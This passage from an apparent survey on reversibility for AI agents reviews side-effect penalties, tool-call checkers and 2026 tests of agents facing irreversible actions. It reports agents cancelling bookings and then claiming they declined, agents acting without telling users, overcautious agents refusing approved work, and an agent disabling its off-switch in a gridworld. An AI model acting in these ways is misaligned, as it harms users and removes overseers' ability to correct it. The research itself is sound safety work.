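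A limit written only in the agent's instructions offers less protection. The agent may ignore it, and the principal may still have to honour the resulting deal under the rules on apparent authority if the seller reasonably believed the agent was authorised to make it. A payment card that declines any charge above $400 prevents the agent from overspending on that card, but the agent could still sign a contract for more. To guard against that, the principal has to tell the other side what the agent may agree to.

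Disclosing a spending limit weakens the agent's position when it is bargaining. A seller who learns that the agent may spend up to $400 has little reason to accept $350. Schelling's board avoided this problem by setting its limit at the price it hoped to pay, but if the seller had refused to go below $17,000, the board would have lost a house worth $20,000 to it.

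## Experiments with algorithms that prefer actions they can undo

Years before language models could use tools, researchers started building algorithms that help agents recognize which of their actions they can undo. They worked mostly in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They tested their ideas on simulated robots and in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

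### Learning the way back

A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs somebody to put everything back after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions, to reduce this work. The forward policy attempts the task and the reset policy tries to return the world to its starting state. With practice, the reset policy also yields an estimate, Q_reset(s, a), of how well a reset would go if the robot took action *a* in state *s*. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the probability that the reset succeeds. The robot may take the forward policy's next step only if

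Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

If a step fails the test, the algorithm cancels it and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, more steps pass and the robot can explore further. A person has to intervene only after a set number of failed resets in a row.

In a gridworld with squares that the agent could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of human resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, but reached the same reward with half the human resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and earned a higher final reward, probably because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

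The robot still has to fall off the cliff, or do something similar, before it learns that it can't get back up. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not when an agent is working on an office's only copy of its files. The method also treats every human reset as equally bad, whether the robot needs it because it broke a wine glass or because it pushed a block out of reach.

### Penalising lost access to states

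A penalty is more flexible than a ban. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty, β × d(x; b), from the agent's task reward. Here *d* measures how much worse the agent's current state *x* is than a baseline state *b*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent will walk around a vase but still break eggs when asked for an omelette.

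An obvious choice for *d* is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all N states:

d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0).

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already at *y*, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if the trip takes time. If we ignore travel time and the baseline gives access to ten states, an action that cuts off two of them scores 0.2 and one that cuts off eight scores 0.8.

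Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability with a simpler measure of reversibility in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler measure therefore penalised both routes equally, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

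The calculation needs a value for every pair of states, which means a trillion values for a world with a million states. It also gives every state equal weight, although people care much more about some than others.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers agents whose designers may have given them the wrong goal. The designers can correct the goal later, but this won't help if the agent has already destroyed something it needs to achieve the right one. Since nobody knows the right goal yet, the paper's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has the agent try to preserve its ability to pursue a set of stand-in goals.

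Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect under stand-in goal *i* after taking action *a*, with later rewards discounted, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅),

and the agent maximises its task reward minus λ × Penalty/Scale. Suppose it could earn 10 under each of two stand-in goals by doing nothing, and an action changes these figures to 4 and 11. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 20, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.23 of reward.

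The stand-in goals could be random. Five of them, each assigning every state an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1, were enough to prevent side effects in small gridworlds. Turner and his co-authors explain that the same damage, such as getting a crate stuck in a corner, tends to interfere with many goals at once. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then moved to SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. A single random goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

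Random goals would probably work less well on an office drive, since they would give payroll records no more weight than an old lunch menu. The 2019 paper suggests using stand-in goals related to the agent's work, such as those it learned in earlier jobs.

### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), estimate reversibility by measuring how often one event comes before another when both occur. This method doesn't require training a reset policy or comparing every pair of states. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a glass and a rubber ball that fall off a table. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the probability of that order is 1. The ball bounces back up, so either order is equally likely and the probability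 is 0.5.

A neural network learns these probabilities by putting shuffled pairs of events back in order, which requires no human labels. If the network is confident enough that one state always comes first, the algorithm treats the step from that state to the other as irreversible. It can then subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for such steps, or reject them and make the agent choose again.

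In Cartpole, a game in which the player moves a cart to balance a pole, rejection with a well-chosen threshold kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps even when the agent picked its moves at random. Standard learning agents typically managed fewer than 3,000.

The penalty suits tasks that sometimes require an irreversible step. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but roughly half of the levels require at least one, so a filter that blocked every irreversible action would make those levels impossible. An agent with the penalty got stuck less often than one without it and solved virtually every level.

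The order of events also depends on the agent's habits. If an agent often archives files and never retrieves them, archiving will look irreversible. Sending an email will look reversible if the recorded state covers only the agent's outbox, which empties after each message. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility within a fixed time window and for applying one threshold everywhere. It replaces the network with a running estimate of reversibility based on the agent's experience, and adds an explicit rollback step.

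### How the penalties go wrong

An agent that is too cautious does nothing. In the AUP tests, an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can no longer pursue any stand-in goal. The penalty then equals the scale, and finishing the task is worth 1 − λ. That is 0.33 when λ is 0.67, but when λ is above 1, the agent does better by never finishing. Turner and his co-authors suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent is running, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

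Eysenbach and colleagues had a similar problem. Their algorithm keeps several estimates of Q_reset. In the gridworld, the agent couldn't solve the task at high values of Q_min if the algorithm cancelled a step whenever any estimate was below Q_min. The agent could explore when the algorithm cancelled a step only if all the estimates were below Q_min.

Other failures come from the baseline, which is the state the agent compares the world with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by other people. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant, where the penalised agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. On the office drive, such an agent might restore files that a colleague had deleted on purpose. The proposed fix is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted.

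But this second baseline can make an agent undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An agent asked to save a contract from automatic deletion could save it and then delete it.

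Turner and his co-authors fix this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the rescue incurs a penalty only once. But this comparison can miss damage that comes later. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such damage, the agent has to simulate several steps of doing nothing after each alternative, which requires a model of the world.

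The table shows how the different versions did in five gridworld tests.

| Version | Leaves crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch alone | Keeps vase safe after rescue | Lets pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, compared with starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
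| AUP, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without a world model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that somebody turns off, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder improvements people want.

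Even the step-by-step baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel would cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car because its behavior is compared with crashing. Following the road would be a better baseline, but an equivalent is hard to define for every task. An agent halfway through moving a database has the same problem if stopping would corrupt the data.

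### Searching for an undo before a tool call

Language-model agents act through named tools, so a designer can write down in advance which tool undoes which. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use such a list to check each call before the agent makes it. Like Waghmare and Sufi's scale, it has five levels and depends on a person's ratings. The program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed ones and scores each step:

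- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry.
- An action that can be undone only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise.
- Compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable scores 0, and so does an effect on the outside world, such as sending an email.

The program gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, compensation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes. Because only the lowest score counts, a sequence of ten such steps also scores 0.855 and passes, even though the agent would have to pay ten fees to undo it.

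Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They compared it with no check at all, with an AI critic adapted from a system called InferAct, and with a simple register of compensating actions. Each combination had 150 attempted runs. These are some of the average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model and task | No check | AI critic | Compensation register | POLAR |
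|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.291 | 0.402 | 0.403 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.440 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
| gpt-oss-120B, shop | 0.455 | 0.401 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| gpt-oss-120B, telecom | 0.093 | 0.203 | 0.047 | 0.113 |

POLAR raised the average reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two that earned the most reward without a check earned less with POLAR. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that had finished without errors, one of the four gains was no longer clearly different from zero.

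POLAR's gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses blocked almost every change to a booking. That version raised Qwen3 8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent that often changes the wrong booking may do better when most of its changes are blocked. The benchmark measures completed tasks, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

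In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because it counted them as effects on the outside world. Customers may legitimately ask for both. A return also undoes a purchase, so the rule against irreversible actions stopped customers from undoing their purchases.

### Setting a budget for undoing

POLAR's threshold combines a person's confidence in an entry with the cost of undoing the action, whereas Canonaco and colleagues treat cost separately. They call an action *k*-bounded reversible if the agent can undo every possible outcome at a cost of at most *k*. The weak version counts the lowest-cost route back from each outcome, assuming good luck, while the strong version counts the highest-cost route the agent might have to take if it is unlucky.

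In the shopping example, adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12 but no strong budget, because the item could keep selling out while the agent tries to put it back in the cart.

The average cost of undoing an action can be modest even when the worst case is unlimited. If each attempt to put the item back fails with probability 0.1, undoing a shipped order costs about 12.2 on average. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages because their planning models contain no probabilities. An agent that maximises expected value would need those probabilities, and might place the order without asking anyone.

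The tests covered 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. The method found a weak budget for 900 of them, and 383 of these also had a finite strong budget. For another 506 of the 900, the agent was certain to get back eventually, but with no guaranteed limit on the cost. All but two of those 506 came from a single problem set. The method showed that 158 actions were irreversible and could not classify the remaining 813. It checked only some of the possible ways back, so there may be others with lower costs. An agent that asked a person about every action without a finite strong budget would have to ask about nearly four-fifths of them.

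### No estimate of what anyone will learn

Being able to undo an action is worthwhile only if somebody is likely to notice a mistake in time. In the earlier rule, p × q × r × L > c, the reset policy's estimate is closest to *r*, the chance that the undo works. The penalties for lost states and goals roughly stand in for *L*, the loss that undoing avoids, and Canonaco and colleagues' budget limits the cost of undoing. None of these methods estimates *q*, the chance that somebody notices the mistake while the agent can still undo it.

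Suppose the agent deletes the weekly template and last year's tax records, and the backups of both expire after thirty days. If restoring each file takes the same steps, POLAR and the budget test will rate the two deletions equally, although staff will probably notice only the missing template in time to restore it.

Turner and colleagues come closest to including learning, because they assume that designers watch the agent and then correct its goal. But their penalty doesn't depend on when, or whether, a correction is likely to come. Eysenbach and colleagues' robot learns from each new attempt, but the threshold Q_min stays fixed regardless of how much the robot still has to learn.

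POLAR could gather information by asking the customer to confirm an action instead of blocking it. Kang and colleagues built a version that does this, but their saved results conflicted with the figures they had first reported, so they withheld the comparison.

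## Controlled tests of language-model agents facing irreversible actions

How much an agent needs an outside check like POLAR depends on what it does without one. In 2026, several research groups gave agents simulated tasks with a planted flaw, such as two customers with the same name, and recorded whether the agents went ahead with the task.

### Two reservations under one name

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two people with that name have reservations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, wrote 16 tasks of this kind. In each one, the agent could search for records, open a record, and take one action labeled permanent in the tool's description. The prompt stated only the agent's role. If two records matched, the agent was supposed to ask before acting.

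The researchers then varied what the search returned. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents took the irreversible action. The first column of figures averages the 36 earlier agents, and the others show the newest Claude and GPT models the researchers could get in October 2026.

| Matching records and what the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
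|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exists, and the search returns it | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Two exist: both listed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two exist: one shown, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two exist: one shown, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Two exist: one shown, and the tool's description mentions the limit | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| Two exist: one shown, with no sign of another | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |

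Most of the earlier agents stopped when they could see both reservations, but 23 of the 36 acted in more than half of their runs when they saw only a count of two. They had usually understood the count, since most gave the right number when a user asked only for that. The outcome seems to depend on whether the agent opens the second record. Agents that opened it rarely acted, while about three-quarters of the other runs ended in the action. That difference could just reflect which agents are careful, but the same pattern appeared within a single model. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%.

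When the search result counted a second record, the newest models always opened it and then never acted. When the result gave no sign of a second record, they acted almost every time. That result looked just like one for a single reservation, so it would be unfair to call the models careless. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted lookup returns the same results whether there is one reservation or two, an agent must act before asking equally often in both cases. Better reasoning can't change this, so preventing the error requires either that the agent ask every time or that someone fix the search tool.

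A user's words can also give an agent something to check. In a second set of tasks, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, and the folder's record showed that it held one item. Twenty-seven earlier agents reliably acted when the folder was empty. When it held an item, they went ahead in 67% of runs if the user had said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% if the user had wrongly said it was empty.

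### What an undo tool changes

In one variant of the reservation test, Zhao and colleagues reran 13 of the earlier agents with an added restore tool and changed the action tool's description to say that the restore tool could undo the action at any time.

Agents that had held back acted more often when the request or the search tool's description changed. When the request named an unambiguous record first and the ambiguous one second, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. When the tool's description warned that it returned only the first match, three agents acted 29 to 38 points more often. Twelve agents acted in at least some runs when the search results showed one record but gave a count of two. Eleven of them told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

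Acting more often can be reasonable when somebody can reverse the step, because such steps need less caution. The researchers' proposed standard allows an agent to act on an unsettled assumption if it tells the user while the action can still be undone. Most of these agents acted, often without telling the user.

This complicates the rule that keeping an undo available is worthwhile if p × q × r × L > c. A restore tool raises *r*, the chance that the undo works. The rule treats as fixed both *p*, the chance of a mistake, and *q*, the chance that somebody notices in time. But if an agent with the tool acts in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have asked, *p* goes up. And *q* stays low if the user never hears that there was a second Sophia Silva, because the user then has no reason to check.

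With made-up figures, suppose that both reservations are equally likely to be the right one and that a wrong cancellation loses 100 unless somebody reverses it. An agent without a restore tool acts on 30% of such requests, so the expected loss per request is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. With a restore tool that always works, it acts on 60%, and the expected loss is

0.6 × 0.5 × 100 × (1 − q) = 30 × (1 − q).

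This is below 15 only if *q* is above 0.5. If users find out only when the agent tells them, which it does a quarter of the time, the loss rises to 22.5 and the restore tool has made things worse. More generally, an undo tool that raises the rate of acting from *a* to *b* reduces losses only if q × r > 1 − a/b. This ignores the benefit of asking users fewer questions, which could be large. A designer could raise *q* by having the software, rather than the agent, notify the user whenever a search finds more than one match.

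The evidence comes from one test of 13 agents, which included none of the newest models. Only a few agents became much more likely to act, though nearly all of them failed to tell the user. Under a fixed rule, an agent counted as having told the user if its final message contained both record numbers or words such as "both" and "another", so the test may have missed some disclosures. The simulated user also had no other way to find out, such as an email from the airline.

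### Refusing after the damage

An agent may also notice the problem too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, with both tasks in a pair using the same simulated software. In one, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change makes that wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. The agent passes the pair only if it does the first task and holds back on the second, by refusing or asking. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

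Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. On average, the models did 81% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59% of those they should not have done. Agents often failed even though they had the relevant information. When the flaw came to light only during the task, it had already appeared in tool output the agent had seen in 74% of the failures.

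In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it took the action and then said it had declined. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, which left the traveller without a seat. The economists' argument for waiting is unusually strong here, because reading the whole request and looking for a replacement would have taken seconds. In another case, three models tried to make a bank transfer of $5,000,000, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

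Post-hoc abstention is rare overall but not for every model. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it in about one in ten of the runs where the task was to change something and the agent should have abstained. It is worse than an ordinary mistake because a user who reads that the agent declined will not look for anything to undo, so *q* drops just when the user needs it to be high.

The study also compared tasks that change something with tasks that only ask for a report. Models held back about equally often on both, at 58.5% and 61.8%. Liu and colleagues infer that models ignore whether an error would be irreversible. The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because many changes are reversible and the study did not vary reversibility by itself. The reservation test did vary it, and some agents responded strongly to the promise of an undo in a tool description.

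The newest models in this study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its results do not cover Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models. A later test, *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), included GPT-6 Astra. It used 60 pairs of tasks in which the user's request stays the same but a change to the software makes it impossible to fulfil. GPT-6 Astra passed 70.0% of the pairs and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna passed 48.3%. Luna also reached 70.0% after the researchers improved its harness (the prompts, tools and control software around the model). The same harness raised the scores of 19 other models by an average of 12.5 points without being tuned for each one.

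The 70.0% and the earlier 59.5% come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Impossible tasks also differ from irreversible ones, because an agent that keeps attempting something impossible may waste time without breaking anything. Still, the result suggests that much of the remaining weakness lies outside the model, where a developer can fix it without retraining the model.

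### Instructions and checkpoints

The easiest fix is to tell the agent to be careful. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to ask before acting if a description fits more than one record or if a record contradicts the user. When the search counted two records, the instruction cut the rate at which the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. But only seven of the 36 agents became more selective, meaning that they still acted reliably when there was one record. Sixteen became so cautious that they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when one record matched and nothing was wrong.

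*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports the same problem in a test with 144 scenarios about staff records and computer infrastructure. In most of them, the agent lacked a necessary detail, could not confirm the state of a system, or had no permission for a binding step. In 24 others, the user had supplied whatever was missing, so the correct action was to proceed. The study tested seven models with no policy on pausing, with a written instruction to pause, and with a checkpoint.

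The checkpoint examines each tool call before it runs, as Kang and colleagues' POLAR does, but it looks for missing details and permissions rather than a way to undo the call. A separate model reads the conversation and judges whether the user has approved the action. The table shows percentages for four of the seven models.

| Model | Hazardous actions blocked: no policy / instruction / checkpoint | Approved actions completed: no policy / instruction / checkpoint |
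|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 83 / 90 | 79 / 4 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 63 / 88 | 92 / 83 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 76 / 90 | 29 / 8 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 82 / 91 | 46 / 63 / 92 |

GPT-4o completed 19 of 24 approved actions without the instruction and one with it. With the instruction, it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Claude Opus 4.6 turned down most approved actions even without the instruction. The checkpoint worked better for every model except Llama, which completed fewer approved actions with it.

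These results probably overstate how well the checkpoint works, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian designed it around the same three kinds of gap that they built into the scenarios. There were only 24 approved actions, so each one shifts a score by about four points. The paper reports 120 hazardous scenarios, but its counts for the three kinds add up to 114. For GPT-4o, the difference between the instruction and the checkpoint is far too large to be explained by the small sample or the mismatched counts, but smaller differences between models may mean little.

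### From simulated tasks to real ones

A simulation lets researchers change one factor and hold the rest constant, so it can show what causes an agent to stop. They can also watch an agent cancel the wrong flight several thousand times without stranding real passengers. But a simulation can't show how often such situations come up in practice.

Zhao and colleagues modified a retail version of τ-bench, a predecessor of the customer-service tests that POLAR ran on, by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the other customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When the lookup required a street address before returning any account, agents could no longer change the wrong account for honest users who knew their address.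 They completed 66.5% of tasks with this requirement, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode.

That is good evidence that the lookup caused the errors. But the researchers added the second customer themselves, and nobody knows how many real shops have two customers with the same name. They also surveyed 418 lookup tools. Among the general-purpose tools that limit their results, about two in five didn't indicate that any had been left out. But nearly all of those return at least ten records, so both customers would appear.

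Most of these simulations are also static. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and the flaw is present from the start, so an agent can learn by looking or asking but not by waiting. Arrow and Fisher's case for keeping options open depends on information that arrives later, such as when a colleague notices a missing file after a week, and none of these tests includes that. They therefore provide little evidence about *q*, except that an agent's silence lowers it. They also can't be used to estimate *L*, because no one bears the consequences. Estimating *L* requires looking at cases in which agents deleted real data.

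### When a question is worth the interruption

If looking doesn't settle the matter, the agent has to decide whether to bother the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for this. The agent compares the expected value of its best action after hearing the answer with the value of its best action now, and asks only if the difference exceeds the cost of the question, *c*:

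E[best value after the answer] − best value now > c.

In one test, the agent played a guessing game in which naming an animal correctly was worth 1 and naming a disease correctly was worth 10. Each question carried the same penalty, and the agent asked more questions before guessing the disease. An agent that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence would treat the two alike.

The rule did well when the penalty for asking was small. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, while the best-tuned simpler method scored 3.65. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the zero from never asking. An agent that calculated these values correctly would not, on average, score below zero. The likely cause is error in the model's probability estimates, on which the calculation depends. Dong and colleagues found these estimates less reliable for diseases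 than for animals.

An undo changes what an answer is worth. Go back to the two reservations, and suppose that cancelling the right one is worth 10 and cancelling the wrong one loses 100. Acting without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so an agent that can't ask should do nothing, and the answer is worth 10. Now suppose that a restore tool always works, and that putting a noticed mistake right and cancelling the correct reservation uses up 4 of the 10. Acting without asking is then worth

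0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × [6q − 100(1 − q)] = 53q − 45.

If somebody notices every mistake, acting is worth 8 and the answer is worth only 2. But if *q* is below about 0.85, acting is worse than doing nothing, and the answer is worth 10 even though the undo works perfectly.

The cost of a question also depends on who else is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search for the missing information, ask the person, or get on with other work. They define the price of shared attention as the extra cost that two agents incur because they share a person instead of having one each. In the simplest case, neither agent can find its answer by searching or has anything else to do. The price is then

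min(w₁, w₂)/a,

where w₁ and w₂ are the costs of delaying each task by one period and *a* is the chance that the person is available in any period. If the delays cost 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the price is 2.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that took these prices into account cost 18% to 31% less on average than simple rules such as always asking. Most of that saving came from weighing searches against questions, which a policy without the prices could do separately for each agent. Adding the prices saved only 1.1% compared with that policy, though the saving grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried the policy on purchasing tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol. The prices made a clear difference only when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, and even then the results varied widely across the ten cases.

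Their agents never act on a guess, so the model contains no irreversible mistakes, but it still provides the penalty for asking that the rule needs. Suppose asking which Sophia Silva the user means carries a penalty of 1 for interrupting the user and 2 for delaying another agent. With the perfect restore tool, the answer is worth 55 − 53*q* once *q* is above 0.85, which falls below the total penalty of 3 only when *q* exceeds about 0.98. So even with a busy user and an undo that never fails, the agent should ask first unless somebody will notice nearly every wrong cancellation.

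## What interface design has learned about undo

Whether someone notices a mistake, such as a wrong cancellation, in time to undo it depends partly on what the software shows them. Designers of ordinary programs have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and they usually let people act freely and make actions easy to undo. They designed for a person who sees the result of each click at once. An agent's principal may see nothing until the work is finished, so only some of the designers' lessons apply to agents.

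### Why programs offer a way back

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made reversibility central to what he called direct manipulation, in which people work on visible objects, for instance by dragging a file into a folder. According to *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996), his 1982 account relied mostly on people reversing one ordinary action with another, such as deleting a mistyped letter or moving an object back. This is enough when small actions have small effects. But people use computers to get large effects from small actions, and someone who has selected a whole document to change its font can erase it with one stray keystroke. Programs need a separate undo command for such accidents.

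Shneiderman advises designers to "permit easy reversal of actions" because people who know they can undo errors feel less anxious and are more willing to explore unfamiliar options (University of Maryland, *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*). Jakob Nielsen recommends a clearly marked "emergency exit" as part of "user control and freedom", because people often do things by mistake (Nielsen Norman Group, *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*). An older wording of this principle, quoted by Müller-Birn (2023) in *Heuristic Evaluation*, adds "Support undo and redo".

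Prakash and Knister's *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* gives another reason for undo, which applies to shared documents. People hesitate to change work that is partly somebody else's, and they will try out ideas more freely if they can undo their own changes without disturbing anyone else's.

### Stepping back through a list of actions

Most undo systems keep a history list, which records each operation along with whatever the program needs to reverse it. To undo the deletion of a character, for example, the program must have kept the character. If somebody has performed operations A, B, C, D and E, there are several ways to use the list:

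- Single-step undo reverses only E.
- Linear undo reverses E, then D, and so on, and can redo them in turn. In 1984 James Archer, Richard Conway and Fred Schneider called the list of operations waiting for redo the "pending script".
- History undo, which the text editor Emacs uses, adds each reversal to the end of the list as a new operation. A person can then undo an undo and return to any earlier state.
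- Selective undo reverses one chosen operation, such as B, and keeps C, D and E.

Someone checking an agent's work will often want selective undo, because the mistake may be far back among steps worth keeping. Selective undo is also the hardest kind to get right. Prakash and Knister give the example of a drawing that contains a circle of radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and a second sets it to 4. If the program undoes the first operation by halving the radius, the circle shrinks to 2, a size it never had. Undoing the second operation then restores the radius to 12, whereas undoing the two in the opposite order restores the original 6.

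Gregory Abowd and Alan Dix worked out in 1992 when a program can safely reverse an earlier step. Dix, in *Moving Between Contexts*, explains the result with two people, Alison and Brian, who are editing the same document. Alison performs operation *a*, Brian performs operation *b*, and then Alison presses undo. Global undo reverses *b*, because it came last. Local undo reverses *a*, which is what Alison probably wants. Local undo has a clear meaning if the two operations give the same result in either order:

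doit(a, doit(b, s₀)) = doit(b, doit(a, s₀)).

Here s₀ is the original document, and doit(a, s) is the document after somebody performs *a* on version s. If the condition holds, the program can treat Alison's action as the last one and reverse it.

Undoing an earlier edit while keeping later ones is harder in text because every insertion moves what follows it. For example, Alison inserts "beautiful" after character 24, and Brian then inserts "adorable" after character 10. To undo only Alison's edit, the program swaps the order of the two so that hers comes last. It also has to change her position from 24 to 32, because "adorable" has eight letters. Otherwise, her word would land eight characters too early. Some operations can't be swapped at all. If an agent creates a folder and a colleague saves a contract in it, nobody can undo the folder's creation without deciding what to do with the contract.

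### Undo in shared documents

Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, tested what undo does in six shared editors when two people change the same cell or shape. In Google Sheets, Google Slides, Figma and the online versions of Excel and PowerPoint, undo restores the state before the user's own last change, even if that erases someone else's later change. Miro, an online whiteboard, disables undo once another person has changed the same item.

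If an agent changes a price from $80 to $90 and a colleague corrects it to $95, undoing the agent's change in the first five editors brings back $80 and removes the correction. Restoring a whole file caused the same kind of loss in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. Miro's approach protects the correction but leaves the agent with no automatic way to undo its change.

Stewen and Kleppmann think most designers chose local undo because they can assume only that people know about their own changes. Agents undermine this assumption. If an agent works in the user's window, its steps may join the user's undo list, so a user who presses undo to fix a typo could reverse a step by the agent that they never saw. If the agent works in a separate session, the user's undo may not reach its steps. A program could offer to undo the agent's changes separately from the user's if it tagged each operation with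 its author and time, as Prakash and Knister's system does.

### Undo Send as a waiting period

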